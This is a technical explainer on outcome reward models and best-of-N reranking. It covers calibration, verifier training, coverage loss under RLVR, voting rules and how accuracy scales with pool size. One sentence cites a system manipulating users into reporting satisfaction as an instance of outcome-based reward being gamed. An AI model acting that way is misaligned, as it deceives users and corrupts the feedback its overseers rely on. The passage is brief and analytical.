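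Pointwise training has done better than pairwise training in comparisons based on the general quality of replies rather than their correctness. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that classifiers chose better replies in best-of-N than Bradley–Terry models did. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found a large advantage for regression, a pointwise method, but the two methods used different labels. The pointwise models learned from ratings, and the pairwise models learned from preferences between the same replies, with indistinguishable pairs left out. When the models are trained to predict correctness, both losses use the same right-or-wrong labels.

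A scorer with very accurate pointwise predictions will also rank well. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) derives an upper limit of ¼√(2 × MSE) on pairwise error, where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. The choice of loss therefore matters most when the scores are inaccurate. Accurate scores are not necessary for correct ranking, though. ORM C ranks two answers correctly even though its score for one of them is very inaccurate.

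### When the size of the score matters

A system that can decline to answer needs scores that are comparable across problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) let a system abstain on the 30% of GSM8K problems where its chosen answer had the lowest score. The error rate on the remaining problems fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. For every 100 problems, the 30 it declined contained about 12 of the 14 errors. These figures are for a PRM, but they report a similar fivefold reduction with an ORM.

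Abstaining in this way requires only that riskier problems score lower than safer ones. With calibrated scores, the operator could also estimate the error rate without an answer key. An offset that varies from problem to problem can make the scores unreliable for both uses without changing best-of-N accuracy.

An ORM that improves reranking can still fail as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a generator to produce answers that score highly. Shum and colleagues compared two early ORMs that raised accuracy by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used for reranking. As a training reward, the first led to steady improvement, but the second made training collapse. The first ORM's calibration error was about a third of the second's. Its AUC, the chance that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one, was higher by 0.095.

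In a later test on four further benchmarks, agents trained with a poorly calibrated ORM solved 10% to 21% of tasks, while agents trained with the team's final ORM solved 19% to 33%. The weaker ORM also had a lower AUC, so poor calibration may not be the main cause of the gap. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same task, which would cancel an offset shared by all of them but not errors in ranking the attempts below the top one. Best-of-N accuracy does not measure those ranking errors.

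In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) test code verifiers in two ways. Given two to five programs, only one of them fully correct, a verifier has to pick the correct one and, separately, rank the whole list. They consider the ranking test the better guide to a verifier's value as a training reward. Learning from wrong judgments as well as right ones improved picking by a similar amount at every verifier size, but improved ranking more in larger verifiers.

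Pointwise training does not guarantee calibrated scores. In *V1* (2026), a language model learns both to solve problems and to rate solutions from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to a value v between 0 and 1. The model receives a reward of 1 − |v − y|, where y is the correct label, but only if v is within 0.2 of y. Without that condition, the model could learn to always answer 0.5, and in practice its ability to solve problems collapsed. But this reward encourages overconfidence. If a solution has a 70% chance of being correct, the model gets the highest average reward by scoring it 1. Under squared error or cross-entropy, the best score would be 0.7.

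### One prediction per token, or one per answer

Cobbe and colleagues' standard verifier predicts after every token of a solution whether the final answer will be correct. The target at every token is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Partway through, the best prediction is the share of solutions with the same beginning that reach the correct answer. For Jeff's problem, that share should be high after "Brad gets 100/5 = 20 dollars" and close to zero after "Brad gets 100 dollars".

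Predicting after every token is harder and noisier than judging only the finished solution, and the token-level verifier learned more slowly at first. It eventually overtook the solution-level verifier, which soon began to overfit the training solutions. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the extra predictions encourage the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout a solution rather than memorise correct final answers.

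Their dropout experiment supports this explanation. Dropout randomly switches off part of the network's internal signals during training, here 20%, which makes memorising harder. With dropout, the solution-level verifier was about as accurate as the token-level one, which improved only slightly. Much of the token-level verifier's advantage therefore seems to have come from resistance to overfitting. The ORMs of AceMath and of Shum and colleagues make only one prediction, at the end of the solution. AceMath's training set has 356,000 problems, nearly 50 times as many as GSM8K's, which should reduce the risk of memorising.

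Token-level scores can also show where a solution goes wrong. In one hand-picked example, the verifier's score falls as the solution progresses, and the verifier rejects the solution after it gives the total as 64 dollars instead of 64 + 16 + 8 = 88.

Additional training on the text of the reference solutions also improved the verifier's accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues reason that understanding the solutions' language better can only help the verifier tell them apart.

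They also varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, partly because a better generator puts more correct answers in the pool. Verifiers much smaller than the generator were still very effective, and the team suspected that the verifiers often relied on rough clues instead of checking the solutions thoroughly.

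Li and Zhu's verifier is far smaller, with about 2 million parameters, and reads the hidden states that the generator has already computed at the end of each reasoning step. When choosing among eight answers on GSM8K, it nearly matched a 7-billion-parameter PRM, but the PRM did better on harder problems. With a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, the small verifier chose a correct GSM8K answer 86.3% of the time. A similarly small verifier that read the text instead did so 82.2% of the time, and its within-problem AUC was 0.52, barely above chance. Li and Zhu's verifier works largely because the generator's hidden states contain information about correctness.

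### Agreement with step labels

Uesato and colleagues found evidence that a large ORM learns to judge whether reasoning is correct without being trained on labels for it. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to output "correct" or "incorrect" after every step of a GSM8K solution. As in Cobbe and colleagues' training, the label at every step depended only on the final answer. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in 162 solutions, so each of the 913 steps could also be labeled by whether the reasoning was correct so far. The ORM's predictions matched these step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

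Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally and comparing. The average over all steps also favours the step labels for a simpler reason. If a solution starts well and goes wrong later, its early steps have the outcome label "incorrect", but the ORM cannot predict the later mistake.

That problem doesn't arise at the last step, where the two labels differ only when the final answer is right but the reasoning is flawed (a label false positive). The ORM still agreed more with the step labels, so it tended to reject these solutions even though such solutions were labeled correct in its training data. However, the sample is not typical, because it came from problems that majority voting got wrong.

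The ORM's choices support the same conclusion. Among solutions with a correct final answer, reasoning errors appeared in 11.4% of those chosen by majority voting, 4.4% of those chosen using the ORM's scores, and 3.5% of those chosen using a PRM's. These estimates are uncertain because annotators often disagreed about whether a solution with the right answer contained a mistake. Counting only errors that both annotators found, the rate is 4.8% for voting and 0.6% for the ORM. Counting errors that either found, the rates are 18.0% and 8.3%.

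These results do not rule out Cobbe and colleagues' suspicion that verifiers rely on rough clues, which was based on verifiers much smaller than their generators. Uesato and colleagues also warn that the agreement may be specific to domains like maths, where flawed reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. In other domains, a bad process can produce a good outcome, as when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

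## Drawing the candidates and choosing one

A system that uses an ORM also needs a way to draw the N candidates and a rule for using their scores to choose one answer. The candidates drawn limit how well any rule can do, and returning the highest-scoring candidate is not always the best rule.

### Quality and coverage

If a generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the oracle succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Over a whole dataset, oracle accuracy also depends on how evenly successes are spread across problems. One generator might solve every problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a single-sample accuracy of 50%. With ten candidates, the oracle reaches 99.9% with the first generator and stays at 50% with the second.

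*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan et al., 2025) points out that a reranker's top-scored candidate is correct only if the best score among the correct candidates beats the best score among the wrong ones, whereas an oracle needs only one correct candidate in the pool. Each additional candidate, correct or wrong, could get the top score. A change that raises coverage but lowers average quality can therefore help the oracle and hurt the reranker.

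Raising the temperature often makes the candidates more varied but also causes more mistakes. The generator chooses each token with probability proportional to e^(logit/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 98% at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. A long solution contains hundreds of these choices, so a higher temperature creates many more chances to pick a wrong token.

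In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with Gemma 2B, a small open model, on the MATH dataset of competition problems. Oracle accuracy rose with N at every temperature, and the best temperature for the oracle also rose with N. When a learned reward model chose the answer, lower temperatures generally worked better. Sampling at a high temperature put more bad answers in the pool, and the reward model sometimes chose one.

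The best setting also varied from problem to problem, so using a single temperature for a whole dataset is a compromise. Where a low temperature worked best, a few candidates did about as well as many, while problems that needed a high temperature tended to need many candidates too.

Changing the prompt is another way to vary the candidates. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 100 solutions to each problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. With the same prompt every time, at least one solution was correct for 82.1% of the problems. Adding varied advice on how to approach the task raised this to 89.9% and made the solutions less similar to one another. Assigning the model varied roles, such as mentor or innovator, gave only 82.6%, and adding grammatical but irrelevant text gave 81.6%.

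Varying the prompts can raise coverage without raising average quality, as an invented example shows. Suppose prompt 1 leads to a correct answer 20% of the time on problem X and never on problem Y, and prompt 2 does the reverse. Single-sample accuracy, averaged over the two problems, is 10% with either prompt. Ten candidates from prompt 1 include a correct one 89% of the time on X and never on Y, for an average of 45%. Five candidates from each prompt include a correct one 67% of the time on both problems.

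Wang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, provided that the prompts differ in which problems they help with and none makes the answers much worse. Their experiments fit these conditions. They added text to the prompt that ranged from baking ideas to a verbatim copy of the question. Oracle accuracy with 40 candidates peaked when the added text contained ideas about the question itself, and fell towards both extremes. Varying the prompt also added to the gains from a higher temperature.

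These are mostly oracle results, since the answers were chosen using hidden tests or reference answers. Wang and colleagues found that the benefit can disappear under majority voting. The example suggests why, since mixing the prompts cuts the frequency of the correct answer to X from 20% to 10%, which makes it less likely to win a vote.

### How further training can shrink coverage

Longer training can improve a generator's single answers while reducing its oracle accuracy, as happened with Cobbe and colleagues' generator. Suppose a generator solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time, and further training changes these figures to 60% and 0%. Single-sample accuracy across the two problems rises from 17.5% to 30%. Oracle accuracy with 100 candidates falls from 99.7% to 50%, because the generator no longer produces any correct answers to the second problem. The improvement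 on the first problem adds almost nothing to oracle accuracy, because 100 attempts were already almost certain to include a success.

The same trade-off appears in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers now widely use to train reasoning models. The generator attempts problems, a program checks the final answers or runs tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR-trained models with the base models they started from in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one answer, but the base models had higher oracle accuracy once N reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at N = 128.

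Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead. The pattern was the same in programming, where passing every test by chance is nearly impossible. Yue and colleagues also read each model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23 of its 25.

Less random output accounts for only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its oracle accuracy improved slightly but remained below the base model's. A model fine-tuned on solutions from a stronger model had higher oracle accuracy than its base model throughout. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones.

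Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 epochs. Over the last 15 epochs, average single-sample accuracy on two fairly hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while oracle accuracy at N = 256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They explain this with the formula for the oracle's success rate, 1 − (1 − p)^N. Its derivative with respect to p is N(1 − p)^(N − 1), which is close to zero unless p is very small. RLVR often samples eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, p is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can't improve its coverage, but it still makes the generator's output less varied.

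To test this, Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Oracle accuracy at N = 256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. After ordinary RLVR, the model also solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model could solve. A model can therefore learn to solve new problems even as its total coverage falls. The evidence comes from one training set and models of one size, and the base model might have solved some of the problems it failed 256 times if given a few more attempts.

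They then designed a training method that weights each problem by how much it could still add to coverage. It was the only method they tested that matched or exceeded the base model's oracle accuracy at N = 256 on all four benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, its single-sample accuracy was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO, a standard RLVR algorithm. Stopping another method after five epochs instead of 20 recovered half of the coverage lost on Minerva but lowered single-sample accuracy by 2.9 points. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise recommends treating problems differently, because easy problems benefit from more concentrated output while borderline ones need variety.

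Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that some loss is unavoidable under certain assumptions. In Liu's model, a generator picks from the same fixed set of strategies for every problem, and training shifts probability towards the strategies that succeed most often overall. For example, a generator might use two strategies equally often, one that always solves 80% of problems and another that always solves the other 20%. Single-sample accuracy is then 50%, and ten candidates almost always include a correct one. If training raises the use of the first strategy to 99%, single-sample accuracy rises to 79%, but oracle accuracy with ten candidates falls to about 82%.

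Liu's proof requires each strategy to be the only one, or nearly the only one, that works on some problems. If another strategy works almost as well on them, training can improve results on some problems without harming results on any. To show that the base model overtakes the trained one, the proof must also assume that the losses reach the hardest problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues' method raised or matched oracle accuracy at every N they tested, up to 256, while also raising single-sample accuracy. Either Liu's assumptions do not hold here, or the base model would move ahead only at a larger N.

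A generator with lower oracle accuracy can still be better for reranking. On MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), GRPO raised the single-sample accuracy of Chen, Zheng and colleagues' model from 64.5% to 77.5% and lowered its oracle accuracy at N = 256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. If a reranker closes the same share of the gap between single-sample and oracle accuracy in both pools, the base model's pool gives better results only when that share is above 80%. With a weaker reranker, the 13-point gain in single-sample accuracy outweighs the 3-point loss in oracle accuracy.

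### Training the generator for best-of-N

Ordinary fine-tuning aims to improve a single answer, but a best-of-N system returns only the answer it selects. Chow and colleagues therefore trained generators based on the selected answer. In their reinforcement-learning methods, the generator produces up to 32 candidates for a training problem, a chooser selects one, and training increases the chance that the selected answer is correct.

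If an oracle chooses the answer, the training objective is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct when each is correct with probability p. With N = 32, the derivative with respect to p is about 23 for a problem that the generator solves 1% of the time and practically zero for one that it solves half of the time, so training concentrates on the hard problems.

Chow and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2B on MATH, and the results depended on what selected the answers during training. In one fine-tuned model, trained with a learned reward model making the selection, reranked accuracy at N = 32 rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, but oracle accuracy did not improve significantly. In another, trained with the true reward making the selection, oracle accuracy at N = 32 rose from 60.0% to 67.0%, but the gain in reranked accuracy was much smaller.

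Most of the gain in reranked accuracy appears to come from better answers rather than better selection. The same training raised single-sample accuracy from 22% to 26%, and reranking added 4.8 points both before and after training. The reward model recovered about 13% of the possible gain before training and, if oracle accuracy stayed at 60%, about 14% afterwards.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards single answers, slightly reduced oracle accuracy on MATH. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it reduced oracle accuracy at N = 16 from 61.6% to 59.8%, while training for best-of-N raised it to 67.1%. Like the RLVR findings, these results show that rewarding single answers can reduce coverage and that a different training objective can increase it.

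### Rules for choosing

Suppose six candidates give three different final answers. One answers A and scores 0.90, two answer B and score 0.50 and 0.45, and three answer C and score 0.10 each. The top-score rule, which best-of-N normally uses, returns A. Majority voting, which doesn't use the scores, returns C.

The score-weighted vote adds up the scores of all candidates with the same final answer and selects the answer with the highest total. The system then returns the highest-scoring candidate with that answer. In this pool, B wins with 0.95, against 0.90 for A and 0.30 for C.

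Top-k voting takes a majority vote among the k candidates with the highest scores. With k = 1 it is the top-score rule, and with k = N it is majority voting. In the example, it selects B when k is 3 or 4 and C when k is 6.

Rakhsha and colleagues' rule, Majority of the Bests, estimates which answer best-of-N would return most often if it were possible to draw many new pools. The top-scored answer can change a great deal from pool to pool. With 64 candidates, about 175 of 500 maths problems had between a 10% and a 90% chance that the top-scored answer would be correct. Drawing many new pools would cost too much, so the rule resamples the existing one:

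1. Draw m candidates at random from the pool of N, with replacement, so that the same candidate can appear twice.
2. Record the final answer of the highest-scoring candidate in the draw.
3. Repeat this many times, usually about 10,000, and return the most frequent answer.

The generator and the scorer don't have to run again. A program can even calculate the result exactly. With candidates ranked by score, the best member of a draw has rank i with probability

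((N − i + 1)/N)^m − ((N − i)/N)^m

The rule follows the scores more closely as m increases. In the example, with m = 1 it returns C, as majority voting does. With m = 2, A wins 31% of the draws, B 44% and C 25%, so the rule returns B. With m = 4, it returns A, which wins 52% of the draws.

If m equaled N, the top-scored candidate would appear in at least 63% of the draws and win each of them, so the method would always choose its answer. Rakhsha and colleagues choose m automatically by looking for a value at which a small change hardly alters each answer's share of wins. They found that m = √N, rounded down, worked almost as well.

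*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) groups the candidates by final answer and discards any answer whose share of the pool falls below a threshold α. In the paper's experiments, it then averages the scores of each remaining answer's candidates and returns the answer with the highest average. With α = 0.2, the rule discards A, which has one candidate in six, and returns B, whose average is 0.475.

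The filter is useful because a scorer can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about rare answers. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error over the generator's answers. An answer with probability α contributes α times its squared error to that average, so the scorer's error on it is at most ε/√α. If ε² = 0.01, the error on an answer with a probability of 4% is at most 0.5. For an answer with a probability of 0.01%, the limit is 10, which is uninformative when scores range from 0 to 1.

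| Rule | A | B | C | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | A |
| Majority vote | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes | C |
| Score-weighted vote | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | B |
| Vote among the top 3 | 1 vote | 2 votes | 0 votes | B |
| Majority of the Bests, m = 2 | 31% | 44% | 25% | B |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.2 | discarded | 0.475 | 0.10 | B |

A wins on scores alone, but the scores are not reliable probabilities. A and B can't both be correct, yet 0.90 and 0.50 add up to more than 1. An ORM scores each candidate separately, so the score can't reflect how often the generator reaches the same answer. Voting adds this information, which helps when correct attempts agree and wrong ones differ, but hurts when the generator keeps making the same mistake, as in Jeff's problem.

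### How much voting adds

Uesato and colleagues chose among 96 solutions to each GSM8K problem and found that a score-weighted vote had an error rate about one point lower than picking the top-scoring solution. The benefit was slightly larger after reinforcement learning. They adopted the weighted vote as their standard rule for both ORMs and PRMs. They also tried selecting after every step of a solution instead of at the end, which increased the error rate by one to two points.

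The best number of voters depends on the size of the pool. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments with 6-billion-parameter models, a vote among the top three to five worked best with 100 candidates, and a vote among about the top 30 worked best with 3,200. The voters' share of the pool fell from 3–5% to about 1%, so the scorer excluded almost all the candidates in both cases.

Voting made a larger difference in Rakhsha and colleagues' experiments. They used two general reward models, ArmoRM and GRM, which were trained on preferences between replies rather than on correctness labels. The following results, in percent, are for 128 candidates from Qwen2.5-3B, scored by GRM. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

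| Rule | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro maths | MMLU-Pro chemistry | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 63.95 | 66.10 | 49.00 | 80.95 | 77.70 |
| Majority vote | 66.40 | 65.60 | 52.50 | 80.40 | 76.20 |
| Score-weighted vote | 67.45 | 64.35 | 53.10 | 81.25 | 54.90 |
| Majority of the Bests | 69.95 | 69.30 | 56.45 | 82.85 | 77.40 |

Each figure has a standard error of about one point. Majority of the Bests beat choosing the top-scored answer in 25 of the 30 combinations of generator, reward model and benchmark. Its largest gain on MATH-500 came with Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, where the top-scored answer was correct 51.55% of the time, the majority vote 60.65%, and both the weighted vote and Majority of the Bests 62.90%. Choosing by ArmoRM's top score was therefore less accurate than a majority vote, which ignores the scores, but the scores contained useful information, since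 adding them to the vote improved accuracy by more than two points.

The weighted vote's sharp drop on CommonsenseQA, to 54.90%, points to a weakness in relying on the size of the scores. The rule works best when the scores are probabilities. If a reward model can give negative scores, each additional vote for an answer may lower its total. Majority of the Bests avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

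Majority of the Bests gains most when the correct answer is the most likely to win but doesn't win reliably. But it effectively runs best-of-N with m candidates instead of N. This hurts its results most on problems where the scorer is accurate but the generator is rarely right, because a small draw will often miss the few correct candidates.

Di and colleagues tested a stronger pairing, Qwen3-4B as the generator and the 7-billion-parameter AceMath reward model as the scorer, with 500 candidates for each problem in MATH-500. Converting their thresholds into numbers of candidates shows how little filtering the top-score rule needed:

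| Threshold α | Candidates an answer needs, out of 500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (top score) | 1 | 83.6% |
| 0.003 | 2 | 86.0% |
| 0.005 | 3 | 86.8% |
| 0.007 | 4 | 86.6% |
| 0.011 | 6 | 86.6% |
| 0.015 | 8 | 87.4% |

Discarding answers that occurred only once gained 2.4 points, well over half of the table's largest improvement. Many of the top-score rule's mistakes therefore came from one-off answers with high scores. But the majority vote alone reached 86.4%, and the best threshold reached 87.4%, a difference of only five problems out of 500. Di and colleagues compared the thresholds on these same problems, so the 87.4% probably overstates what a threshold chosen in advance would achieve.

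In their theory, the recommended threshold α is three-quarters of the probability that the generator answers correctly. That probability varies between problems and is unknown for a new one. If the threshold is too high, the filter removes a rare correct answer that the top-score rule might have chosen.

The gain from voting ranges from about one point in Uesato and colleagues' experiments to 11 points with Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM on correctness labels for samples from the generator it would rerank. ArmoRM was trained on neither correctness labels nor samples from the generator it reranked. This may explain much of the difference, because a more accurate scorer makes fewer mistakes for a vote to correct, though the models and problems differed too.

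### When answers cannot be matched

Every voting rule depends on matching final answers. The final answers in GSM8K are all integers, so Uesato and colleagues could compare the text directly. For MATH-500, Di and colleagues used a program that checks whether answers are mathematically equivalent. If the program treated 1/2 and 0.5 as different, it would split their votes.

Correct programs rarely have the same text, so each candidate counts as a separate answer and a majority vote is a tie among all N candidates. A weighted vote has only one score to add for each answer, so it returns the top-scored candidate. Majority of the Bests also returns that candidate, because it has the highest score in more draws than any other. In Best-of-Majority, every answer has a frequency of 1/N, so the frequency threshold removes either all the candidates or none.

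If suitable inputs are available, running all the programs on the same inputs and grouping programs with the same outputs can make voting possible again. With proofs, every attempt at a given theorem ends with the same statement, so a vote on the conclusion is unanimous even if every proof is wrong. The differences that matter are in the reasoning, and valid proofs can take quite different routes. For both programs and proofs, selection usually depends on scoring each candidate individually or comparing candidates directly.

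## How accuracy changes with more candidates when the scorer makes mistakes

Adding candidates never lowers oracle accuracy, but it can lower reranked accuracy, because an extra wrong answer may outscore the correct ones. Reranked accuracy can rise towards 100%, level off below it, or rise and then fall, depending on the scorer's mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues saw it peak at about 400 candidates on GSM8K and then fall.

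### Levelling off

Suppose a scorer can only accept or reject each candidate. On a given problem, each candidate is correct with probability p. The scorer accepts a correct candidate with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The system returns one of the accepted candidates at random, or any candidate if the scorer rejects them all.

A candidate is correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. In a large pool the scorer almost certainly accepts something, so accuracy tends to the share of accepted candidates that are correct:

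limit = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

More candidates can't raise this limit, because they add right and wrong acceptances in the same proportion.

Take p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The scorer accepts 26% of candidates, and 0.18/0.26 = 69% of those are correct. For a pool of N candidates, accuracy is

0.69 × (1 − 0.74^N) + 0.027 × 0.74^N

The first term covers pools with at least one accepted candidate. The second covers pools in which the scorer rejects every candidate, and a random candidate from such a pool is correct 2.7% of the time.

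| N | Reranked | Oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 68% |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 63% |
| Limit | 0.69 | 1.00 | 62% |

Using more than 16 candidates raises reranked accuracy by less than one point. The share recovered falls in each successive row of the table, even where reranked accuracy rises, because oracle accuracy rises faster.

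As the number of candidates grows, the odds that the returned answer is correct approach p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f. Here a single answer has odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 4, an accuracy of 0.69. Halving f to 0.05 would raise the accuracy limit to 0.82, but accepting every correct answer would raise it only to 0.71. A stricter scorer that accepts 9% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones has the same ratio and therefore the same limit. It needs far more candidates to approach that limit, because it would reject every answer in a pool of 16 about two-thirds of the time.

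Rakhsha and colleagues give a real example, a maths question from MMLU-Pro that their generator answered correctly 30% of the time. Best-of-N with the ArmoRM reward model stayed below 80% accuracy on this question, even with large pools. By the odds formula, a plateau at 80% would mean a ratio of about 9, so the invented scorer above is not unusually bad.

### Rising and then falling

Suppose a scorer ranks 1% of the wrong answers above everything else, but otherwise ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The misranked answers might be unlike anything in its training data, which is how Shum and colleagues explained the declines they saw in ORMs trained on few examples.

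With p = 0.2, these top-scored mistakes make up 0.8% of the generator's answers. The system succeeds if the pool contains none of them and at least one correct answer. The probability that the pool contains none is 0.992^N. From this we subtract 0.792^N, the probability that the pool contains only ordinary wrong answers:

accuracy = 0.992^N − 0.792^N

| N | Reranked | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
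| 5 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Accuracy peaks at 15 candidates. Beyond 200, the system does worse than a single unreranked answer. If the scorer made a tenth as many of these mistakes, accuracy would peak at 0.98, but with only 25 candidates. It would still tend to zero as the number of candidates grows.

This scorer makes fewer mistakes than the accept-or-reject scorer, but a single wrong answer with the top score is selected no matter how many candidates are correct. The accept-or-reject scorer gives every accepted answer the same score, so correct answers are selected in proportion to their share of the accepted answers.

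### The top end of the scores

Most ORMs give continuous scores, but the same reasoning applies. For a given threshold, T is the share of correct answers that score above it, and F is the share of wrong answers that do. The share of answers above the threshold that are correct is pT/(pT + (1 − p)F), the same formula as before. As the pool grows, the winning score rises, so accuracy depends on T/F at higher and higher thresholds. If T/F approaches a nonzero constant, accuracy levels off. If T/F grows without bound, accuracy approaches 100%, and if it falls to zero, accuracy does too.

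A measure that covers the whole range of scores can therefore be misleading. AUC is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, counting a tie as half. It is 0.90 for the accept-or-reject scorer and 0.99 for the scorer with the top-scored mistakes. But with 46 or more candidates, the accept-or-reject scorer returns more correct answers.

The same thing can happen with smooth distributions. Suppose wrong answers have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The AUC is 0.91. With p = 0.2, 65% of the answers scoring above 3 are correct, but only 48% of those above 5, 20% of those above 6 and 3% of those above 7. About one answer in 740 scores above 6, so the top-scoring answer in a pool of several thousand usually does too, and it is then no more likely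 to be correct than a random pick. If both standard deviations were 1 and the means were 0 and 1, the AUC would be only 0.76, but accuracy would tend to 100% as the pool grew.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give an exact formula for this relationship. It uses the ROC curve, which plots T against F as the threshold moves down from the highest score to the lowest. The curve's slope at the origin is the value of T/F at the very top of the range. For a single problem, best-of-N accuracy depends only on p and this curve:

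accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N − 1) dF

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

The part subtracted from 1 is the chance that a wrong candidate wins. Any of the N candidates could be the winner, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. For a wrong candidate, F is the share of wrong answers that outscore it, and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. ψ(F) is the chance that another candidate scores lower, and all N − 1 others must score lower for the wrong candidate to win. For a perfect scorer, T = 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N, the oracle's accuracy. For the scorer with top-scored mistakes, T is 0 until F reaches 0.01 and 1 after that, and the formula gives 0.992^N − 0.792^N.

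With two candidates, accuracy depends only on p and AUC, and equals p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC. The share recovered is then 2 × AUC − 1, or 80% and 98% for the two invented scorers. AUC is therefore exactly the right measure when N = 2. With larger pools, the top of the range matters more, and in the limit accuracy depends only on p and the slope s at the origin:

limit = sp / (sp + 1 − p)

If some share of the correct answers outscores every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

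Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy never falls as N grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. Accuracy can therefore fall only if answers in some range of scores are less likely to be correct than answers with lower scores. The top-scored mistakes are an extreme example.

Their results also show that accuracy in large pools can't be predicted from accuracy in small ones. For any scorer whose limit is below 100% and any number n, there are other scorers with almost identical accuracy in every pool of up to n candidates, including one whose accuracy tends to 0% as the pool grows and another whose accuracy tends to 100%. This is possible because small pools seldom contain rare answers. If a mistake makes up 0.01% of the generator's output, a pool of 20 has a 99.8% chance of not containing it, but a pool of 100,000 almost certainly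 will. Knowing that the curve is concave rules out a fall in accuracy but doesn't show how far it will rise.

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models prompted to rate answers from 0 to 10, rather than with trained ORMs. On one GSM8K question, several scorers gave nearly the same accuracy with up to three candidates and then diverged. On the whole GSM8K test set, scorers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well in small pools and differed only in larger ones. For individual questions, the formula's predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. But the team used the same 1,000 answers per question to estimate the ROC curve and to measure accuracy, so the match confirms the formula but doesn't show that it could have forecast the results.

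Rejection sampling draws answers one at a time and returns the first to score above a threshold. When the scorer's ROC curve is concave, this method is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, because it can stop early when a good answer appears. It saves computation but has the same accuracy limit as best-of-N. It is also harder to run in parallel, and the number of samples varies from one problem to the next.

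### When problems differ in difficulty

These formulas treat p as fixed, but some problems are much easier for a generator than others, so putting a dataset's average p into the plateau formula gives too high a limit. Suppose p is 0.38 on half the problems and 0.02 on the other half, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 throughout. Single-sample accuracy is 0.20, and the formula gives a limit of 0.69 for that average. The limits for the two halves are actually 0.85 and 0.16, which average 0.50. The oracle's limit is 1.00 either way. The loss on the hard problems outweighs the gain on the easy ones because the limit rises steeply when p is small and flattens as p grows.

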